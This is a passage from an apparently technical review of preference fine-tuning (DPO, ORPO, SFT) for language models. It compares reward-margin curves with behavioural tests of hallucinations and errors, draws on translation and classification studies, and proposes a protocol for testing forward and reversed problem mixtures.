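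ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a true answer in unusual words gets a low score, and a false answer that copies most of the reference can get a high one. Models with higher multiple-choice scores therefore did not necessarily write more falsehoods. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute F-DPO's lower text scores to shorter, more cautious answers. They did not report whether the written TruthfulQA answers were true, so the comparison does not show whether MC1 predicts truthful writing.

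### Separating the margin from the data in translation

A translation study provides clearer evidence because it compared different losses on the same data. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a language model trained for translation, to translate millions of English sentences into five languages. They then used an automatic detector to find translations that had little to do with the source. For each bad translation, they sampled 40 alternatives from the same model and kept the best. This produced about 16,600 pairs, with the good translation as y+ and the hallucinated one as y−.

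The training loss combines a preference loss, which widens the likelihood gap between y+ and y−, with an SFT loss, which raises the likelihood of y+. Training with this combined loss cut the hallucination rate on new sentences from 0.127% to 0.005%. In three languages absent from the new training data, the average rate fell from 0.273% to 0.030%. Translation quality dropped slightly, but mixing in the model's earlier preference data reversed most of the drop.

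Tang and colleagues then trained with each part of the loss alone. The table gives the number of hallucinated translations of roughly half a million development sentences.

| English into | Before training | Preference loss only | SFT loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
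| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

SFT on good translations alone reduced total hallucinations by 39%, but they became more common in three of the five languages. The preference loss cut hallucinations by 81% to 95% in every language except Russian, where it ruined about one translation in six. These results are good evidence that much of the reduction came from making the bad response less likely, and equally good evidence that widening the margin is unsafe without something to keep y+ likely.

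Likelihood displacement could explain the Russian failure, but Tang and colleagues did not report likelihoods. They chose the training settings for each loss using only sentences on which the original model had hallucinated. That may be why the settings for the preference loss worked so badly on ordinary Russian sentences.

The quality of the pairs mattered too. When Tang and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold to collect more examples, the larger training set included milder errors, and the final hallucination rate was 0.018% instead of 0.005%. The same detector selected the training pairs and measured the results, although a separate check for repeated phrases also showed an improvement.

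Depending on the language, 58% to 86% of these hallucinations were translations that repeated the same words over and over, which is quite different from stating a false fact. The model had also written y− itself, which probably helps explain why lowering its likelihood changed the model's behavior so much. Deng and colleagues' y−, by contrast, was another model's solution to a different problem.

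## Using margins and behavioural tests on the same fine-tuned model

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg counted hallucinated translations but did not report likelihoods. Deng and colleagues measured likelihoods and benchmark accuracy, but in separate training runs, and they did not sort the wrong answers by type. A researcher can measure margins and run behavioural tests on the same checkpoints, and each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

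| | Likelihood margin | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A fixed y+ and y− for each question, and access to token probabilities | Questions with checkable answers, and a way to judge them |
| Cost per checkpoint, for 100 questions | 200 scoring passes | 800 written solutions, at eight per question, plus judging |
| Detects early | Shifts in probability that have not yet changed any answer | New kinds of error that nobody thought to score |
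| Misses | Every answer outside the pair | Rare errors, and small shifts in probability |
| Can be fooled by | Shared wording, familiar text, response length, numerical precision | Strict answer matching, judging errors, refusals, length limits |

### The cost of one checkpoint

Scoring a probe set of 100 questions, each with a y+ and a y− of 1,000 tokens, takes 200 passes over about 200,000 response tokens, plus the questions. Under teacher forcing, the model processes all the tokens of a response at once, so a 7-billion-parameter model on one modern data-center GPU should finish in under a minute. If the set contains both directions of each problem, the same 200 scores also give the question effect, because every answer appears once after its own question and once after the paired one.

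Sampling eight answers per question gives 800 solutions. At 1,000 tokens each, the model must generate 800,000 tokens, writing each answer one token at a time. Full solutions are often longer. At 5,000 tokens each, the total is 4 million, or 20 times the number scored for the margin, and a judge must then read them. Fine-tuning can also change how much the model writes. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* that DPO raised a model's average answer length on one benchmark from 1,584 tokens to 5,920.

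Even 800 answers give only a rough estimate of an uncommon error. If a model writes the paired answer 1% of the time at one checkpoint and 2% at the next, the expected counts are 8 and 16, a difference of less than two standard errors. It therefore makes sense to score likelihoods at every checkpoint and draw the largest samples at only a few.

### What training software records

TRL, the open-source library that Deng and colleagues used for DPO, records much of the likelihood data by default. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, their rewards, the reward margin and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. None of the listed metrics tests answers that the model generates itself. The closest is the share of tokens in the chosen response that match the model's top prediction, which still relies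 on teacher forcing. SFT has no rejected response, so a researcher who wants a margin at that stage has to add a probe.

Software differs in how it scales these numbers, so margins from two tools are not comparable until someone has checked how each tool calculates them. In a sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, the chosen reward is 0.0536, the rejected reward is 0.0322 and the margin is 0.0021. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between the two rewards, but the logged margin is a tenth of that difference, perhaps because the software multiplies by β a second time.

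Documentation also influences how people interpret the curves. Fireworks AI, which offers fine-tuning as a service, tells users that increasing margins indicate the model is learning preferences. Hugging Face adds on its page that DPO typically widens the margin by making dispreferred responses less likely rather than preferred ones more likely.

Some growth in the margin is almost inevitable. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, analyze a simplified model with only two responses. If every label agrees, the DPO margin grows for as long as training continues, roughly with the logarithm of training time. If a share ε of the labels is reversed, the margin settles where the two opposing pushes balance:

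final margin = (1/β) × log[(1 − ε) / ε]

With β at 0.1, this gives a margin of 46 nats when 1% of the labels are reversed and 22 nats when 10% are. A wider margin can therefore reflect longer training or more consistent labels.

### HalluGuard's widening gap

In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether a document supports a claim and to justify its decision. They used ORPO with about 75,000 pairs of responses. An appendix plots the gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses, which grows during training. According to the caption, this means the model is progressively learning to prefer the chosen examples.

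The reward curve does not show what the model learned to prefer. The chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the gap between their rewards could widen as the trained model picks up the larger model's style. The evidence for HalluGuard's performance comes from its written classifications. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, averaged 75.7% over 11 datasets, compared with 73.8% before fine-tuning. The score rose on six datasets and fell on five, which a single reward curve cannot show.

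Bergeron and colleagues also report that replacing ORPO with SFT alone lowered average accuracy to 48.1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so poor judgment may not be the whole explanation. The test counts any answer in the wrong format as an error, and the SFT model may have broken the format more often, but the paper does not break down the errors. It also does not report accuracy at intermediate checkpoints, so it cannot show whether the likelihood gap and accuracy grew together.

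### Both measurements in the same runs

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured both likelihood margins and behaviour at several checkpoints. Yuan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on training pairs about company filings with eight random seeds, using DPO on per-token likelihoods plus an SFT term that keeps the preferred response (y+) likely. The model then wrote answers to 160 questions for each of three tasks in the same field: extracting details from a passage, writing a command for a search tool, and assigning a request to one of five categories.

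| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in the correct answer's ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing tool commands | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choosing a category | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The reward margin on the training pairs rose to about 7, and it was almost as wide on held-out pairs. At least 96% of the growth came from rejected responses becoming less likely. The margin therefore widened while one task was unharmed and another lost 30 points. The likelihoods of the correct answers ranked the tasks correctly by damage but were a poor guide to its size. The correct category lost only 1.4 times as much ALP as the correct tool command, but category accuracy fell more than eight times as far.

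The margin came from the preference pairs rather than the questions in the three tasks, so this tests the training curve as a monitor. For the extraction task, Yuan also scored two wrong versions of each answer. With all eight seeds, the wrong versions lost more likelihood than the correct answer did, so the margin between correct and wrong answers widened while accuracy held steady.

Both tests also produced misleading numbers. Midway through training, extraction accuracy seemed to fall to 61.6% under strict matching, but it was 98.8% once the scorer accepted "1" and "Item 1" as the same answer. With identical fine-tuning, the final margin was 7.1 when Yuan stored each of the base model's weights in four bits and 3.0 when he used 16 bits.

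Behavioural tests run only at the first and last checkpoints can miss a peak in between. In the category task, the share of invented categories peaked at 19.6% midway and fell to 10.6% by the end, while the share of valid but wrong categories kept rising.

### Four combinations of results

The margin and the number of wrong answers can each go up or down between two checkpoints, or between a control and a fine-tuned model.

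| Margin | Wrong answers | Likeliest explanations | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | Fewer | The model distinguishes the responses better, or it refuses more often | Count correct answers and refusals separately on held-out questions |
| Wider | More | y− lost probability to other bad answers, or y+ became less likely too | Plot both likelihoods, then score the wrong answers the model now writes |
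| Narrower | Fewer | The model learned both texts and when to use each, or y− contains useful steps | Compute the question effect |
| Narrower | More | The model confuses the two questions, or training damaged it generally | Count how many of the new errors answer the paired question |

Several studies of DPO have found wider margins alongside more errors. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, compared 16 DPO configurations for a customer-service agent. Performance improved where the reward of y+ stayed positive, that is, where y+ remained more likely than under the reference model. Where that reward turned negative, the agent lost earlier abilities despite wider margins. It is therefore sensible to check the likelihood of y+ first, but this is not enough, since it hardly changed in Yuan's runs and performance on the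 category task still fell. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff: one way of selecting training data made a model better at telling responses apart but worse at writing them.

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can have a narrower margin and still behave better. They collected responses that broke an instruction, for example by using three bullet points instead of two, and wrote a new prompt for each response that it would satisfy. They trained one model with DPO on 1,443 ordinary pairs, and another on those pairs plus 282 reversed pairs, in which the faulty response is paired with its new prompt and becomes the preferred one. The table gives per-token reward margins on 146 held-out cases. The means are calculated here from the two published margins.

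| | Ordinary pairs only | With reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin after the original prompt | 0.540 | 0.292 |
| Margin after the new prompt | −0.349 | 0.011 |
| Mean of both | 0.096 | 0.152 |
| Score for following instructions over several turns | 76.4 | 79.2 |

The mean, which measures how much training added to the question effect, was higher in the mixed model, although testing only the original prompts would suggest that mixing had nearly halved the model's ability to tell the responses apart. A second set of cases written by a different model showed the same pattern. The mixed model also had a lower hallucination rate on a tool-use benchmark (0.53 against 0.66), the same rate as the model before training. Giving the reversed pairs the wrong prompts produced a reward margin between those of the two models but a lower score than the correctly matched pairs, so the benefit depended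 on the match between prompt and response.

Deng and colleagues' interpretation predicts a narrower margin and more wrong answers. Xu and colleagues' formula suggests that, in DPO, a model that could not tell a forward question from its reverse would have a margin of zero, because each answer would in effect be preferred half the time, making ε one half. But a model trained for too long on a small dataset could also make more errors, and those errors need not be answers to the paired question.

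### A protocol for the forward and reverse mixture

A fair test would start with training sets of equal size. Randomly holding out 50 of Deng and colleagues' 1,000 problems, along with their reversed versions, would leave 950 in each direction for training.

| Training set | Forward problems | Reversed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 950 | None |
| Reverse only | None | 950 |
| Paired mixture | 475 | 475, from the same problems |
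| Unpaired mixture | 475 | 475, from the other problems |

Every model would train for the same number of updates. The comparison between the two mixtures matters most, because only the paired one gives the model both versions of the same problem. But the unpaired mixture covers twice as many original problems, so a small advantage for it would not prove much. Before training, someone should check by hand that each held-out reversed problem has a definite answer.

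Several random seeds are necessary. Pollanen (2026) found in *The Viscosity of Logic* that DPO runs with identical settings but different seeds could give a Mistral model logic scores of opposite sign. Five seeds for each of the four training sets would make 20 runs. Deng and colleagues' 7B models took about three hours each to train on four GPUs, so the 20 runs would take about 60 hours on the same hardware. Five checkpoints per run, plus the shared starting model, would give 101 models to test. Testing them all on the 100 held-out questions would require 20,200 scoring passes and, at eight answers per question, 80,800 written solutions. Checking final answers automatically and sending only the failures to a judge would reduce the number of solutions to be judged.

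At each checkpoint, the researcher would record the likelihoods of y+ and y− for every question and plot them separately, along with the question effect for each answer. All the scores should use the same numerical precision. The judge would label each written solution as correct, wrong or belonging to the paired question, and would also mark unfinished solutions and refusals. Paired solutions can share numbers and even conclusions, so the researcher must fix the rule for the third label before training, and people should check a sample of the judge's decisions without knowing which model wrote each solution.

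The last step is to check whether likelihoods and errors change together. A correlation across checkpoints can mislead because both usually change during training. In Yuan's category task, the correlation between seed-averaged margin and accuracy over five checkpoints is about −0.8. But from the third checkpoint onward, accuracy rose slightly while the margin doubled. It is better to correlate the changes between checkpoints and to compare seeds at the same checkpoint. With only five seeds, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the researcher should also test whether the questions whose margins narrowed most are the ones the model now gets wrong.

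A behavioural test must measure errors in the answers the model writes. Pollanen reports a correlation of −0.91 between the DPO margin and logic scores for LLaMA-2-7B, across 13 values of β. But those scores are themselves likelihood margins on three logic problems, so the result shows that one margin tends to fall as the other rises, and it gives little evidence about what the model writes.

Deng and colleagues' interpretation would gain support if the paired mixture had the smallest question effect on held-out questions and produced the most answers to the paired question. The two changes should occur on the same questions, and the change in likelihood should appear no later than the errors.

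If wrong answers became more common but few of them were answers to the paired question, that would support the objection that a margin doesn't show where probability goes. The margin combined with the likelihood of y+, or of the wrong answers the models wrote, should then predict errors much better than the margin alone.

The case for counting only written answers would be strongest if models with similar likelihoods made very different numbers of errors, or if the question effect shrank considerably while the answers stayed the same. A nonsignificant difference is not enough to show that answers stayed the same. Yuan set a limit of five percentage points in advance and accepted accuracy as unchanged only if the 90% confidence intervals lay entirely within it. Tool commands failed that test even though their accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, because one interval extended to a loss of 5.3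 points.
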